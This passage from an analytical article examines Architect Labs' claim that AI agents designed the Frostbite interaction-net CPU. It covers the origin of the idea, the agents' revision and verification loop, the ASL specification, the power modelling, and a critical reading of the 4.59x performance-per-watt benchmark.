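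Neither TechSpot nor Faisal reports that Tendrils helped design Frostbite. Architect Labs refers to Vine and Tendrils' essay as it would to outside work. Vine is open source, so Architect Labs could use it without a partnership. On this evidence, Tendrils contributed only through its published work.

The eight days between the two companies' announcements matter little, because Vine had been public for about 20 months when Architect Labs announced Frostbite. Architect Labs or its agents could have come across the idea long before Tendrils announced its funding. It is unclear whether an agent found Vine in its reading or a staff member pointed it out.

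### What "zero architectural priors" can mean

The phrase "zero architectural priors" suggests that the agents had no starting design, that they chose interaction nets themselves, and that the idea was new. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

It is plausible that nobody gave the agents a starting design. Architect Labs says so, and Faisal reports its statement that no human wrote the architecture. The company also disclosed that two people wrote the specification for its earlier chip, Redwood, so it does not seem to make a habit of hiding such help. But the 141-page document listed requirements and constraints, and some of these presumably came from people. A limit on the chip's area, for example, would rule out some architectures without being a design. It is also unclear who wrote the "first proposal" at the start of the project timeline.

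The claim that the agents chose interaction nets themselves is harder to judge. Architect Labs says agents did the reading and modelling and narrowed the options. That could describe an agent that came across Lafont's paper among hundreds of others and found that a chip based on it did best in the models. It could also describe an agent that was given 20 papers, including five on interaction nets that an engineer had added because the subject interested them. The agent makes the final choice in both cases, but in the second the engineer has already done much of the selecting.

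Even without such a folder, the agents had some prior knowledge, because their training text probably included discussions of HVM2 and interaction nets. An experienced human architect has the same kind of background and wouldn't be expected to forget it, but wouldn't be described as having no priors either.

Several people had already proposed processors based on interaction nets. Architect Labs partly accepts that the idea was not new. It cites earlier work on interaction nets, and it describes what surprised its staff as "novel hardware implementations and runtime features".

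### Whether the choice counts as a discovery

Architect Labs can still argue that its agents discovered something. Finding that an old drug works against a disease it was never used for is a discovery, even if chemists have known the molecule for decades. Similarly, the agents had to recognise that a little-used idea from mathematics suited a particular set of programs, and then show that a chip could work that way. Their choice carried some risk, because nets do not always work as well in practice as in theory. *Δ-Nets* describes how, in earlier methods of translating functional programs into nets, bookkeeping nodes pile up until handling them overwhelms the useful work.

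Choosing interaction nets also leaves most of a chip's design to be decided. XXIIVV shows that three kinds of node and four rewrite rules are enough for any computation, so a designer could build circuits for only those. But numbers would then have to be made out of nodes, and adding two numbers would take many rewrites. Salikhmetov notes that other sets of nodes often represent data more naturally and efficiently. A chip with a special node for whole numbers and an adder can do a sum in one rewrite, but each special node needs circuits, which take up area. Lafont's paper could not have settled how many special nodes a 7-nanometre chip should include, how large its memories should be, or how to join the loose ends when two tiles rewrite neighbouring pairs at once.

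Engineers dropped graph reduction machines partly because each took years to build, which gives the company another argument. If agents can turn a neglected idea into a complete layout quickly and cheaply, engineers can try many more such ideas, including some that will fail. That would be useful even if the agents never had an original idea. Architect Labs also had performance figures in the same month that Tendrils still had none.

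However, by 2026 the case for an interaction-net processor was already available online in plain English, along with a working compiler, and it was strong enough to attract $30 million from investors. An engineer who spent a week looking for radical alternatives to the conventional CPU might well have found it. Architect Labs' reasons for using nets are also close to those that people outside the company had already given. The word "discovered" in the announcement's title will probably lead readers to credit the agents with more than picking a promising proposal from the literature.

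More accurately, the agents selected interaction nets and may have discovered ways of building them in hardware. That is still a substantial claim, since most of the work of designing a processor comes after choosing a general idea. Any originality would then be in the circuits, and the company would need much more detailed evidence to show it.

### Records that could settle the question

The most useful records would be the staff's first prompts and a list of the papers the agents read, including who supplied each one. These would show whether "interaction net" first appeared in an engineer's prompt or in an agent's notes after a broad literature search.

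With the Python models, an outside architect could test whether the choice had a sound basis by rerunning them with realistic overheads for wires and memory ports and checking whether interaction nets still came out ahead. Janapa Reddi's checklist in *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims* includes the rule for rejecting a design and the person responsible for the decision. For this stage, that means the reason each rival idea lost and the name of whoever approved the result.

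The 141-page document may still exist. In its timeline, Architect Labs calls the agents' working copies "worktrees", a term from Git, which programmers use to track changes to files. Git keeps old versions of any file saved to a project's history, even after the file is deleted. If the agents saved the PDF there, the company could recover it and see which account deleted it and when. The account name would not prove whether a person or an agent deleted it, because agents can work under a person's account.

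Architect Labs could also repeat the exploration, for example by giving fresh agents the same goal and the same programs ten times. If they chose interaction nets in nine of the ten runs, the choice would probably follow from the task and what the AI models already knew, and would be hard to attribute to a hidden hint. If they did so only once, the original choice would look more like luck or human guidance. Architect Labs could also repeat the runs with an older AI model, trained before Vine and HVM2 appeared, and give it no access to later material. If that model also arrived at an interaction-net processor, it would be much stronger evidence that the agents worked out the idea themselves.

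None of these records would show whether the circuits are new. To find out, someone would have to compare Frostbite's RTL, feature by feature, with the Reduceron, HVM2's methods for sharing work between threads, and the processor Tendrils is designing.

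## How the agents revised and checked the design

After the first RTL exposed the bad estimates in the 141-page document, swarms of agents working in parallel repeatedly proposed and tested changes to the chip. Only the changes that did well became part of the design. Faisal reports that Architect Labs considered 58 ideas and kept 37.

*AI自研CPU架构Frostbite 模拟能效达4.59倍* (ITBear, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the most detailed press account of the loop. It reports that each change had to match the specification, perform well on a fast software model of the chip, work as a circuit, and pass a power measurement. The article gives its source only as "the internet" and dates the announcement four days too late, so its details need some caution, though those that also appear in other reports mostly match.

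An invented example shows what the four checks involve. Suppose an agent notices that tiles often perform the same two rewrites one after the other, and proposes a single instruction that does both. It adds the instruction to the specification, changes the compiler to use it, and updates the software model. If the test programs run faster on the model, the agent writes RTL for the new instruction. Synthesis then gives the area of the extra circuits and shows whether they can finish within a clock tick. Finally, power software calculates how much energy the circuits use while a program runs. These "measurements" are all calculations, because nobody has made the chip.

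The agents worked on such changes in separate worktrees, the Git working copies shown in the company's timeline. Separate copies keep one agent's unfinished work, such as a half-built memory circuit, from breaking the other agents' tests, and they let an agent delete a failed experiment without affecting the others.

Two changes that help separately may not help together, so the combination must be tested again when they go back into the main design. For example, one agent might enlarge each tile's memory so that fewer nodes spill into the L3 cache, while another packs the nodes more tightly for the same purpose. Once the nodes are packed, the larger memory may only waste area. Architect Labs ends its project timeline with "ablations", which are tests that remove one feature at a time to see how much it contributes. These could show which of the 37 ideas still improve the design, but TechSpot,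 Faisal and ITBear do not report the results.

They also do not report which AI models the agents ran on, how many agents made up a swarm, what the computing cost, or how long the project took. The project took less than four months if it began after the company announced Redwood in August 2026, but it may have begun earlier.

### Why the agents stopped writing specifications in English

After the 141-page document was deleted, the agents described the hardware in ASL, a language Architect Labs had developed for its own use. According to Faisal, this was meant to keep the agents from drifting into ambiguous specifications in ordinary language.

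The ambiguity can cause trouble in a queue between two tiles, which is a small memory that holds what one tile has sent until the other is ready for it. An English specification might read, "The queue accepts an item whenever it has room." Suppose the queue is full, and the receiving tile removes an item in the same clock tick that the sending tile offers a new one. One agent may decide that the queue now has room, and design a sending tile that deletes its copy at once. Another may decide that the queue is still full during that tick, and design a queue that ignores the offer. Both agents have followed the specification, but the new item is lost. This would be serious on Frostbite, because every value has exactly one owner and there is no second copy to recover.

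A formal specification removes the choice. For example, it could state that an item enters the queue in a given tick if and only if the sending tile offers one and the queue held fewer than four items at the start of that tick. The agent working on the sending tile must then make the tile keep its copy of the item when the queue starts the tick full.

Human engineers also write ambiguous sentences, but they can often ask each other what they meant. An agent starting in a fresh worktree may have only the files. When many agents edit one design, each unclear sentence can lead to several incompatible circuits before anyone notices. Software can also check a formal specification automatically, for example to find instructions whose results are undefined.

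Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, has a different language that is also abbreviated ASL, described in its *Architecture Specification Language Readers’ Guide* (2025). According to Reid's *Arm Architecture Specification Language (ASL)*, Arm spent its first 20 to 25 years writing specifications after the processors, to document what engineers had already built. Arm now writes and tests them before implementation starts. Its language grew out of the pseudocode (informal program-like text) in its manuals. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, says in a blog post that nobody had ever tried to run that pseudocode and that it was full of trivial syntax errors. Even a specification that many engineers rely on can contain mistakes that people notice only when a computer has to read it.

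Architect Labs was therefore following an established practice when it gave its agents a formal language. Synopsys' *Formal ISA Verification for Custom-designed Processors* describes ASIP Designer, a commercial tool that generates RTL, a compiler and a simulator from a processor description written in a language called nML. It is unclear from the press reports on Frostbite how much of its RTL or compiler was generated automatically from ASL. ITBear describes the circuit as a separate step with its own check, which suggests that agents wrote at least some of the RTL themselves.

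### Arcmodel, the fast model of the chip

Arcmodel is a software model of all of Frostbite, written in ASL. ITBear reports that Arcmodel runs about 200 times as fast as an RTL simulation. An RTL simulator computes every register's value at every clock tick. A model like Arcmodel can represent a rewrite as one event that takes, say, three ticks, and skip the thousands of signals that change in the meantime.

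Arcmodel's speed lets a swarm test more ideas. Suppose each of the ten programs in the search set took an hour in RTL simulation. Running all ten for each of 58 ideas would take 580 hours of computing, compared with just under three hours on Arcmodel. The agents could save RTL simulation for the ideas that looked promising.

A fast model is useful only if its results are close to those of the slower tools. ITBear reports that power estimates were at first off by nearly 250%, and that automated revisions reduced the error to within 5%. It does not say what the estimates were compared with. The reference was presumably a more detailed calculation based on the circuits, so the 5% is a difference between two computer estimates, and a manufactured chip could differ from both.

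If the 250% is a share of the correct figure, the early estimates were too high, since an estimate of power can't be more than 100% too low. A part that drew 10 milliwatts would have appeared to draw almost 35. Such an error does little harm when agents compare two designs if it inflates every part of the chip equally, but it can reverse a decision if it affects some parts more than others. Suppose a change saves 10 milliwatts in the network between tiles but adds 15 in the memories, so the chip draws 5 more overall. A model that overestimates only the network's power by 250% would show a saving of 35 milliwatts there, and the change would appear to save 20 overall. With an error of 5%, the network saving would appear to be at most 10.5 milliwatts, and the agent would reject the change.

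Architect Labs' timeline has a stage called "alignment" between the exploration of architectures and the later rounds of changes. The name may refer to this work of making the specification, the model and the circuits consistent.

It is unclear who wrote Arcmodel. Faisal says the team built ASL and wrote the model in it, while ITBear says the agents built the model. A model of the whole chip has to describe what each tile does, how tiles exchange work and how long each operation takes. That is a large part of the architecture, so if engineers wrote the model, they did much more than set the goal and choose the test programs. Faisal also reports that no human wrote the architecture, which fits better with ITBear's version. Faisal may be using "the team" to mean the company and its agents together.

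### How 58 ideas became 37

About 64% of the ideas survived, which seems high for a search that could test changes quickly. Swarms of agents can produce more than 58 small edits, so the count probably covers larger ideas, or only those that reached the later checks. If the agents had already discarded hundreds of weak proposals after a quick run on Arcmodel, the 64% would be a poor measure of the quality of their suggestions.

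If each of the 37 changes raised performance per watt by only 3%, together they would almost triple it (1.03^37 ≈ 2.99). But the power estimates have a 5% error, which is larger than a 3% gain, so an apparent improvement could be a loss. This risk is reduced because most of the chip stays the same when an agent makes one change, so errors in the unchanged parts largely cancel out in a comparison of the two versions.

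ITBear lists the checks but not the score a change needed to pass. Any rule for passing involves a judgement about what matters. Suppose a change makes gemm, the matrix multiplication program, 10% more efficient and json 4% less efficient, and doesn't affect the other eight programs in the search set. The geometric mean rises by about 0.5%. The change would pass a rule based only on the mean, but an engineer who wanted a chip that handles every kind of program reasonably well might reject it, especially if the change also made each tile larger.

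The reports do not say who wrote the rule or who made the final decisions, and a script could have applied the rule. The cover of Janapa Reddi's textbook shows a design loop under human control, in which each round ends with a decision to accept, reject or escalate. Escalating presumably means passing a difficult case to a person. If Architect Labs worked this way, its engineers may have settled the cases where one program gained and another lost. If a script made every decision, the engineers' influence was in the rule it applied.

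### How a proof links a specification to a circuit

The loop may have used formal verification as well as tests to check the design against the specification. Bourgeat (2022) notes in a doctoral thesis on hardware proofs that passing a test gives only weak assurance about the design as a whole.

The queue is small enough to show how a proof works. The specification describes it as a list in which items join at the back and leave from the front. The circuit has four storage slots, a register that records which slot to read next, another that records which to write next, and a counter. An engineer first defines when the circuit matches the list. The counter must equal the list's length, and the occupied slots, starting from the one to be read next, must hold the list's items in order.

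The engineer then proves that the list and the counter match when the chip starts up, because the list is empty and the counter is zero. The engineer also proves that if they match before a clock tick, they match after it, whatever happens during that tick. Together, these proofs show that they match after every tick for as long as the chip runs. Only four things can happen in a tick, and the table shows how each one affects the counter in a correct circuit and in a faulty one.

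| During the tick | Length of the list | Correct counter | Faulty counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| An item enters | up by 1 | up by 1 | up by 1 |
| An item leaves | down by 1 | down by 1 | down by 1 |
| One item enters and another leaves | unchanged | unchanged | down by 1 |

The faulty circuit subtracts the departing item but doesn't add the arriving one. If the queue holds two items when one leaves and another enters, it still holds two, but the counter reads 1. After one more item leaves, the counter reads 0, so the receiving tile treats the queue as empty while an item is still inside.

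A test in which items never enter and leave during the same tick would miss this error. An attempted proof would fail on the last row, showing the engineer where to look. If each slot holds 64 bits, the four slots can contain 2^256 combinations of data, far too many to test. The proof covers them all because it doesn't depend on what the items are.

Bourgeat describes two ways of carrying out such proofs. In the more common one, people state properties that a circuit must have over time, and software checks them by solving a large set of Boolean equations, whose variables can only be true or false. The thesis instead uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument that people write in it. Bourgeat put both the circuit designs and their specifications into the proof assistant and connected them there.

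### What the agents may have proved about Frostbite

Lean is also a proof assistant, and ITBear reports that ASL can be converted into a form that Lean can check. This and the requirement that each change agree with the specification suggest that formal methods were part of the daily work on Frostbite. But ITBear, TechSpot and Faisal don't name any property that the agents proved.

A proof could show that the specification is consistent, for instance that no instruction has two conflicting results, or that an optimised version of an operation in ASL always gives the same answer as a simpler version. Both would be useful, but the RTL could still contain the faulty counter. To rule that out, the agents would also have needed a description of the RTL in Lean, as in Bourgeat's framework, or another tool to compare the circuits with the specification. The press reports mention neither.

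In the title of its announcement, Architect Labs calls Frostbite "verified end-to-end by AI". This does not necessarily mean that a proof covers the entire chip, because chip designers use "verification" for tests as well as proofs. Synopsys describes a combination of simulation and formal methods as common for processors, and Architect Labs had used both on Redwood.

A proof that strong confluence also holds on the hardware would be especially valuable for Frostbite. Strong confluence ensures that the answer doesn't depend on the order of rewrites, but the mathematical proof for interaction nets doesn't consider the limited memory of a real chip. Two tiles with full queues could each wait for the other to make room, and the program would never finish. A proof about the hardware would have to show that this cannot happen or that the chip can recover from it.

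Running programs on Arcmodel can't replace such a proof. Reid points out in *ARM's Architecture Specification Language* that a specification may permit several correct behaviours. A computer running the specification follows one of them, whereas verification has to consider them all. A successful run on Arcmodel likewise tests only the order in which the rewrites happened to occur.

Even a complete proof cannot show that the specification is right. Suppose the queue's specification required only that the queue never lose an item it had accepted. A queue that never accepts anything would meet this requirement, and the proof would pass Lean's check. The specification also has to require the queue to accept items when it has room and eventually deliver them, and someone has to notice that these requirements are missing.

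The danger is greater if agents write the specification, the circuit and the proof, because the same misunderstanding can appear in all three. Comparing results with answers that came from neither the agents nor the company helps to catch it. For example, SHA-256 has published test values, so an agent could run the sha256 program on Arcmodel and compare the result with those. A review by experienced engineers would help too, but the reports do not say whether anyone outside the swarms reviewed the ASL specification. According to ITBear, Architect Labs plans to publish Frostbite's RTL and instruction set. Outsiders could then check the circuits themselves, and could judge the company's proofs if it also released the ASL and Lean files.

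### Idle tiles that take work from their neighbours

During the revisions, a feature appeared that lets idle tiles take work from their neighbours or power down. TechSpot reports that nobody had asked for it. ITBear makes the slightly weaker claim that human designers had not explicitly specified this behaviour, which would still be true if an engineer had told the agents to keep every tile busy without explaining how.

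The feature addresses uneven workloads, a common problem in parallel machines. A program may begin on one tile, and each rewrite can create more active pairs there while the neighbouring tiles have none. Suppose a tile has 1,000 independent rewrites waiting, performs one per tick, and shares a quad with three idle tiles. Alone, it needs 1,000 ticks. If the four tiles split the work equally and the transfers add 50 ticks in total, they finish in 300.

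Sequential programs have little work for tiles to share, so powering down the unused tiles saves energy. The saving could be considerable. ITBear reports that distributing the clock signal accounted for 41% of Frostbite's energy on average over 20 programs, and a tile that stops its clock saves its share of that energy.

Computer scientists call this technique work stealing, and it is decades old. Cilk, a programming language developed at MIT in the 1990s, made it well known. In Cilk, each processor keeps a list of its own tasks and takes one from another processor's list when its own runs out. The idle processors do the searching, so busy ones lose little time. The software that runs Go and Java programs uses the same method. In 2007, Intel researchers proposed a hardware version called Carbon, which built task queues into a multicore chip so that cores could share very small tasks quickly.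 The engineer who was looking for co-founders in 2025 had planned something similar for an interaction-net processor. Engineers also routinely switch off idle parts of a chip.

The AI models behind the agents had probably learned about work stealing from their training text. The loop also rewarded it, since keeping tiles busy or turning them off would usually raise performance per watt. A human architect with the same goal would probably have considered it early. The episode is therefore better evidence that the agents could choose a suitable known technique without instructions than that they could invent a new one.

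They may still have found a new way to build it. Hardware for work stealing needs rules for which neighbour to try first, how many active pairs to move at a time, and when a transfer isn't worth making. It also has to prevent two idle tiles from taking the same pair, because both would rewrite it and produce duplicate results. On Frostbite, the wires attached to a pair must still lead to the right nodes after the move. These mechanisms use energy. According to ITBear, the scheduler and the network between the tiles together account for 26% of Frostbite's energy, compared with 6% for fetching, decoding and issuing instructions.

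### From synthesis to the final layout

The agents took the design as far as a layout for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. The number refers to a generation of chip technology and is not the size of any particular part. TechSpot, Faisal and ITBear do not name the software used for synthesis and layout. Companies such as Synopsys and Cadence sell programs for both, so "designed by AI" probably includes a good deal of work done by conventional tools that the agents ran.

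Faisal reports that one quad occupies 0.792 square millimetres, which is about 0.2 square millimetres for each tile with its share of the L3 cache. ITBear says the full design has 16 tiles. If it consists of four such quads, it needs about 3.2 square millimetres, plus space for any circuits that connect it to other hardware.

The clock speed was 800 MHz at synthesis, or one tick every 1.25 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and 500 MHz in the final layout, or one tick every 2 nanoseconds.

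Wires that are longer than synthesis estimated can cause a drop of this size. Suppose the gates on the slowest path between two registers take 0.9 nanoseconds and synthesis estimates 0.35 for the wires, for a total of 1.25. During layout, a memory may be placed beside one of the gates, so the wire has to go around it. If the wires now take 1.1 nanoseconds, the path needs 2 nanoseconds, and the clock has to slow to 500 MHz. Layout also reveals small differences in when the clock signal reaches different registers, and designers leave a margin for these. The reports do not specify which of these effects slowed Frostbite.

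Engineers can often recover some of the lost speed by splitting a slow path across two clock ticks, moving the blocks closer together, or using larger gates, which switch faster but draw more power.

The fall in clock speed also raises the question of whether the agents checked each change with a complete layout or only with synthesis, which is much faster. ITBear lists circuit implementation among the checks, but that could mean either. If the agents used only synthesis, they judged changes before the real wire lengths were known. An idea that needed many connections between distant circuits could then have looked better than it was and ended up among the 37.

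## How Frostbite performed on programs the agents had not seen

For the final evaluation, Architect Labs compared one Frostbite quad with one conventional processor core on all 25 programs. The two are close in size, at 0.792 square millimetres for the quad and 0.895 for the reference core. The company's main measure was performance per watt, which is equivalent to the work a chip does with each joule of energy. A chip with twice the performance per watt needs half the energy to run a program, but it may take just as long.

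All the figures are pre-silicon, meaning that they come from models and simulations. ITBear gives the fullest set:

| Measure | Programs | Frostbite's score (reference core = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt | all 25 | 4.59 |
| Performance per watt | search set (10) | 6.02 |
| Performance per watt | held-out set (15) | 3.83 |
| Performance per watt | conv2d, the best result | 23.12 |
| Performance per watt | Fibonacci, the worst result | 1.15 |
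| Performance per unit of area | all 25 | 8.77 |

Even the lowest score is above 1, so Frostbite used less energy than the reference core on every program. It used 13% less on Fibonacci and 96% less on conv2d, the image filter. Both programs were in the held-out set, so Frostbite's best result came on a program the agents had not tuned it for.

TechSpot points out that the overall average relies on the ten programs the agents tuned for. The 3.83 figure is therefore a better starting point for estimating how Frostbite would perform on a new program of a similar kind.

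### How the scores combine

The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product. It suits ratios better than the ordinary average does. Suppose chip A is twice as efficient as chip B on one program and half as efficient on another. A's scores relative to B are 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary average is 1.25, so A looks 25% better. But B's scores relative to A are 0.5 and 2, so B looks 25% better too. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

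The overall score should follow from the scores of the two sets, with each set counting according to its number of programs:

(6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25) ≈ 4.59

It does, so the three published figures are consistent.

One very high score can still raise a geometric mean noticeably. Leaving out conv2d, which scored 23.12, lowers the mean of the fifteen held-out scores from 3.83 to about 3.37, the fourteenth root of 3.83^15 / 23.12. The table shows the mean without the best program, the worst, or both.

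| Left out | Held-out set | All programs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.83 | 4.59 |
| conv2d | 3.37 | 4.29 |
| Fibonacci | 4.17 | 4.86 |
| both | 3.66 | 4.54 |

Convolution accounts for a modest part of Frostbite's lead, since it runs the other held-out programs on less than a third of the reference core's energy.

### How fast the quad is, and how much power it draws

The press reports don't give separate averages for speed and power, but the published ratios imply them. Performance per unit of area is speed divided by area, so multiplying 8.77 by the ratio of the areas gives the speed:

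8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895 ≈ 7.8

Performance per watt is speed divided by power, so the quad's power relative to the core's is 7.8 / 4.59, or about 1.7.

If the core takes ten seconds to finish a job and draws one watt, it uses ten joules. The quad would finish the same job in about 1.3 seconds, draw 1.7 watts and use 2.2 joules. It would use less energy because it finishes sooner, even though it draws more power while running.

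This inference holds only if Architect Labs calculated both averages from the same runs and assumed the same clock speed for both. The AI-generated summary of 快科技's *纯AI造CPU！从零自创指令集* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the 8.77 as an average over all the programs, which is consistent with the first condition. If the figure for area assumed the 800 MHz that Frostbite reached at synthesis, instead of the 500 MHz of the final layout, the correct figure would be about 5.5, and the quad would be about 4.9 times as fast as the core.

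### Where the energy savings come from

The reference core has little reordering machinery, so most of Frostbite's savings must come from elsewhere. The energy figures in ITBear's article suggest they come from memory.

On average across 20 programs, memory uses 57% of the conventional core's energy, and fetching, decoding and issuing instructions uses another 27%. On Frostbite, memory uses 38% and instruction handling 6%, but the scheduler and the network between tiles add 26%. Distributing the clock signal uses 49% on the conventional core and 41% on Frostbite. These shares add up to more than 100% on both chips, so the clock energy must also be counted in the other categories.

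Comparing shares alone can mislead, because Frostbite uses much less energy in total. The next table sets the conventional core's total at 100 units, which makes Frostbite's 100 / 4.59, or about 22. The results are approximate because the shares cover 20 programs and the 4.59 ratio covers 25.

| Use of energy | Conventional core | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 57 | 8 |
| Fetching, decoding and issuing instructions | 27 | 1 |
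| Scheduler and network between tiles | not listed | 6 |
| Everything else | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 22 |

Memory accounts for 49 of the 78 units saved. If the conventional core used no energy to fetch, decode and issue its instructions, it would still use 73 units, and its performance per watt would rise by only 37%.

This makes the reduced inputs matter more, because most of their data probably fit in memories close to the circuits. If full-sized inputs tripled Frostbite's memory energy and left the other core's unchanged, Frostbite's lead would fall from 4.59 to about 2.6. But the other core's caches could also overflow, which would raise its memory energy, and Frostbite might then keep or extend its lead.

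Fibonacci scored low even though it has a great deal of parallel work. The program finds each number by adding the two before it, and finds each of those in the same way. Computing the 20th number takes 21,891 function calls, but the longest chain of calls is only 20 deep. Four tiles can share the calls and finish sooner, but sharing does not reduce the energy each call uses, and performance per watt depends on the energy for the whole job. One possible reason for the low score is that each call handles only a few small numbers, which a conventional core keeps in its registers and nearest cache, so Frostbite has little memory energy to save. By contrast, convolution reads many pixels and filter values for every point of the new image, and a simple core also uses many instructions to calculate their addresses.

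The number of programs in the energy breakdown may also indicate when the team added the last five programs. If the breakdown covers the original 20, someone may have run the ten original held-out programs before the team chose the last five. But the team could also have made the breakdown later and left out five programs for another reason.

### Why the held-out score is lower

Frostbite's lead is 57% larger on the search set than on the held-out set. The agents may have tuned the chip too closely to the ten search programs, or the held-out programs may suit it less well.

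The mix of categories in each set cannot explain much of the gap. Parallel and sequential programs make up half of the search set and a third of the held-out set. Recursive programs make up a fifth of both, and staged and branching programs make up the rest. If each category had the same average score in both sets, parallel and sequential programs would have to average about 15 times as high as staged and branching ones to produce the whole gap. All 25 scores lie between 1.15 and 23.12, so a 15-fold difference between averages is very unlikely.

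The particular programs within each category could still matter. The recursive programs in the held-out set include Fibonacci, while those in the search set are mergesort and the queens puzzle. Chance could also have put more of the easy programs in the search set. If scores typically differ from their mean by a factor of two, randomly dividing the programs into sets of ten and fifteen would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The published results are therefore compatible with either heavy tuning to the search set or very little.

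Architect Labs could distinguish between these explanations by running an early version of Frostbite, from before most of the 37 accepted changes, on both sets. The early scores below are invented.

| Version | Search set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Final design | 6.02 | 3.83 |
| Early design, if the held-out programs suit Frostbite less | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Early design, if tuning caused the gap | 2.00 | 2.00 |

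In the first invented case, the gap existed from the start and the agents' changes tripled both scores. In the second, the changes tripled the search score but did not quite double the held-out score. What really happened could lie between these cases. The company may still have the early versions in its Git history.

The ablations at the end of the company's timeline could answer the same question in more detail, but the press reports do not give their results. If the chip's score fell by a fifth on both sets when idle tiles could no longer take work from their neighbours, work sharing would be a general improvement. If removing a special instruction lowered only the search score, the agents had probably fitted that instruction to the ten programs.

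Neither explanation removes the lead on the held-out programs. If the design was tuned to the search set, 6.02 is too optimistic for other software, but 3.83 is still the result on programs outside that set, as long as nobody used the held-out scores to change the design.

### The reference core

In its announcement, Architect Labs calls the reference core a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU". "Silicon-proven" means that the core has worked in a manufactured chip. A superscalar core can start more than one instruction per clock cycle. This one is dual-issue, meaning it can start two, and it starts them in program order.

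Suppose the core has to load a price from memory, add tax to it, and then multiply two unrelated numbers that it already holds. The addition can't start until the price arrives. An in-order core also delays the multiplication, because it comes after the addition in the program. An out-of-order core could start the multiplication at the same time as the load.

The company's description is therefore accurate, but many readers will picture the much larger out-of-order cores in laptops and servers. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, includes "in-order core" in the headline, which makes the comparison clearer.

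A modest core is easy to beat on speed but can be hard to beat on energy use, because it draws little power. Large out-of-order cores run a single program much faster and often use more energy per instruction. Compared with one of those, Frostbite might have a smaller lead in speed, or none, but a larger lead in performance per watt. ITBear reports that Architect Labs plans to make this comparison.

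The company says it cannot name the core for legal reasons, which is plausible because licences for commercial processor designs and chip-design software can restrict publishing test results. Without the name, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison or check whether the core performed as well as it should have. It is also unclear which caches the 0.895 square millimetre figure includes.

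The quality of the core's programs matters just as much. Frostbite ran programs in Vine, while the core presumably ran ordinary C or C++ versions, since Architect Labs uses a C++ program for its five-queens illustration. The press reports do not specify the language, the compiler or its settings. A compiler can produce slow code if the user leaves its optimisations off. If better settings halved the energy the core needed for every program, Frostbite's overall lead would fall from 4.59 to 2.3.

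Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, are another example. Many small cores have them, and they suit convolution well because it repeats the same multiplication for every pixel. If the core could have used them to run conv2d with a quarter of the energy but did not, the fair score for that program would be 5.8, and the overall mean would be 4.34.

The comparison would be far less fair if the core had run the Vine programs themselves, because it would have had to emulate a rewriting machine in software and use several instructions for each rewrite. Nothing in the press reports suggests that Architect Labs did this, but publishing the source code of both versions would rule it out.

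The implied speeds are another reason to ask about the programs. If four tiles together are 7.8 times as fast as the core, each tile is nearly twice as fast as the whole core, with less than a quarter of its area. That may be possible if one rewrite does the job of several ordinary instructions, but it is harder to believe if the core had the faster clock. Small cores in 7-nanometre phone chips have run at about 1.8 GHz. A tile at 500 MHz would have to do about seven times as much work per clock cycle as such a core.

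Architect Labs may instead have run both designs at a similar, slow clock speed. That would be a reasonable way to compare two architectures and need not distort performance per watt much, but a buyer could run the conventional core at its full speed. If the test held a 1.8 GHz core to 500 MHz, Frostbite's real speed advantage would be closer to 2x than 8x. The core's clock speed and the number of ticks each program took would show whether this happened.

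### Calculating power before there is a chip

Engineers can calculate a chip's power before manufacture because most of it goes into switching signals between 0 and 1. A simulator runs a program on the circuits and counts how often each signal switches. Power software then combines the counts with data from the factory about the gates and wires:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

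Activity is how often a signal switches per tick, and capacitance is the charge its wire and gates take on per volt. The software adds up the results for all signals and includes leakage, the small current that flows through transistors even when nothing switches.

By the same formula, a slower clock reduces speed more than performance per watt. At half the clock speed, the chip draws half the switching power but takes twice as long, so the job needs the same switching energy. Total energy still rises somewhat because the chip leaks power for longer. Voltage has a stronger effect on energy, and if a finished chip needed 5% more voltage than planned to work reliably, its switching energy would rise by about 10%.

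The company's power estimates could still be off by up to 5%, which would put the overall lead between about 4.4 and 4.8 times. Only a very large error would remove that lead. If Frostbite drew twice the calculated power, it would still be 1.9 times as efficient as the reference core on the held-out programs. On Fibonacci, however, 15% more power would erase the advantage.

Errors matter less if the company modelled both designs in the same way, because a mistake in the factory's data would affect both and largely cancel out. *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (Dosi, 2026) reports that all of the company's measurements come from simulations, and 快科技's summary gives the two areas for the same manufacturing process. Both points suggest that the core's figures also come from a model, even though the core exists in silicon.

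R&D World reports that Architect Labs ran Redwood, its earlier chip, on an FPGA (a chip with rearrangeable circuits) and used the measurements to estimate how Redwood would perform if made on a Samsung 8-nanometre process. The company then compared that estimate with measurements of a real Nvidia product, the Jetson Orin Nano. Because only the Redwood figure was an estimate, an error in it could not be cancelled out by a similar error in the Nvidia figure.

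It is also unclear how much of a computer the models cover. A working computer needs main memory outside the processor, connections to that memory and a power supply that wastes some energy. If the calculation covers only the quad and the core, a whole device's energy use would fall by less than a factor of 4.59. For example, if the core uses ten joules for a job and the rest of the device uses another ten, Frostbite would cut the total from 20 joules to about 12, provided the rest of the device used the same amount as before. The rest might use less, because the job would finish sooner.

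### Plans for further tests

Architect Labs plans an online playground where anyone can run programs on an FPGA version of Frostbite. An FPGA can carry out the same logic as the finished chip, but more slowly. Outsiders could run programs that the company did not choose, check whether Frostbite's answers are correct, and count the clock ticks each program takes. They could also use larger inputs to see what happens when the data no longer fit in the tiles' memories, if the FPGA version imitates the chip's memory delays accurately. They could not measure the chip's power on the FPGA, because its rearrangeable circuits use far more energy than fixed ones.

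The planned release of the RTL and the instruction set would let a university group run Frostbite and an open-source conventional core through the same synthesis, layout and power software. This would avoid the problem of the secret reference core, since everyone could see which core the group had used and how it had compiled the programs. The result would still be an estimate, but it would come from people with no stake in the company.

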